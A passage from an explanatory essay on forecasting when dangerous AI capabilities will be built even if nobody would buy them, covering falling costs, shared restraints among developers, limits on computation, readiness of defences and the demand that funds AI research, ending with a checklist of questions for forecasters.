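| Now | $1 billion | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | $167 million | 6 | 6% | 7% |
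| 2 | $28 million | 36 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 216 | 89% | 93% |

For the first two years, a forecast that nobody would build the capability would look right. By the end of the third, somebody almost certainly would have built it. The assumptions are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With Tadepalli's slower rate, the chance that somebody has built it passes 50 per cent about two years later. In this example, the budget claim stops being true within a few years, so the capability is only delayed.

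### What if the groups don't decide independently?

Laws, professional norms and shared funders can stop many groups at once, which matters most when there are many possible builders. Suppose a forecaster thinks *p* is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent for every group, depending on whether such a restraint works. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 groups builds the capability within a year falls from 63 to 43 per cent. With ten groups, it falls only from 10 to 9 per cent.

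When groups share a restraint, a year in which none of them builds the capability is evidence that the restraint works. If none of the 100 groups builds it in the first year, the chance that the restraint works rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the chance that somebody builds it the next year is only about 10 per cent. This reasoning fails if the law changes or a new funder appears.

Bostrom and colleagues give a successful example from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. But Bostrom and colleagues also warn that national laws may only recreate the problem among countries, since the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

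Laws that limit computation are also hard to keep effective, because building the same capability takes less computation every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within five years to cover the same capability. backslashN worries that unmonitored computers may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, or already are.

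The average *p* can also be low even when one group is determined to build the capability. Suppose 99 groups would never build it and one certainly will. The average is 1 per cent, but the chance that somebody builds it is 100 per cent. If instead all 100 groups would either build it together or hold back together, the same average means a chance of only 1 per cent. A forecaster therefore learns very little from the average alone, and should look for the group most likely to go ahead.

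### Will defences be ready?

A dangerous capability may do less harm if it arrives late. Pilz and colleagues point out that the improvements that lower costs also let the richest developers train even better models. These developers are therefore likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first and can prepare for others to get them, for example by finding and fixing flaws in software. They warn that in biology, attackers may have such an advantage that better models don't help defenders enough.

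The delay that Drexler predicts for AGI agents matters for the same reason. According to *Book Review*, by the time such agents are built, AI services could help people notice and stop a dangerous one.

Suppose 100 groups can build a capability, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of doing serious harm with it. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 63 per cent. If defences stop nine in ten builders from doing serious harm, each group's chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the total chance falls to about 10 per cent. But if a lower price later lets 1,000 groups build the capability, the total chance returns to about 63 per cent.

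The argument about defences is weaker for capabilities without buyers, because a leading company may never build such a capability and so would have nothing to test its defences against. It could build one for that purpose, as researchers do with model organisms, but the forecaster would then have to count the company among the builders.

### Customers pay for the falling price

Demand for other products matters a great deal, even for a capability nobody wants to buy, because it pays for the research and hardware that make the capability cheaper to build. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, on two graphics cards sold for video games. Purchases by video game players had funded the development of such cards and made them affordable for this research.

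AI companies' customers and investors now have this effect on a much larger scale. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT. He estimates that each doubling of the total research done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though anything from 1.4 to 5.7 would fit the evidence.

If that relationship holds, efficiency would eventually improve half as fast if research grew half as fast. A fall in price that would have taken five years would take ten. A forecaster who expects AI sales to collapse therefore has a better reason to predict a long delay than one who knows only that a particular capability has no buyers.

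Strong sales of other AI products can also slow projects without buyers by making chips and researchers more expensive. This could keep a curious academic from starting, but it probably doesn't outweigh the effect of efficiency gains, because nobody has to outbid a company to use a method it has published.

### What to ask instead of "who would buy this?"

The answers to these questions are all uncertain, so a forecaster should give ranges and work out which of them changes the result most:

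1. Could the capability appear as a by-product of something people already buy? If so, counting builders will underestimate the chance.
2. What would it cost to add the capability to the best model a builder can get?
3. How fast is that cost falling, and would it keep falling if sales of related products dropped?
4. How many groups could pay for it this year, and how many could in five years?
5. Which group has the strongest reason to build it? A rich enthusiast or a frightened government may matter more than a hundred indifferent companies.
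6. Does one law, norm or funder restrain most of these groups, and what would end that restraint?
7. How much harm could the capability still do by the time somebody builds it?
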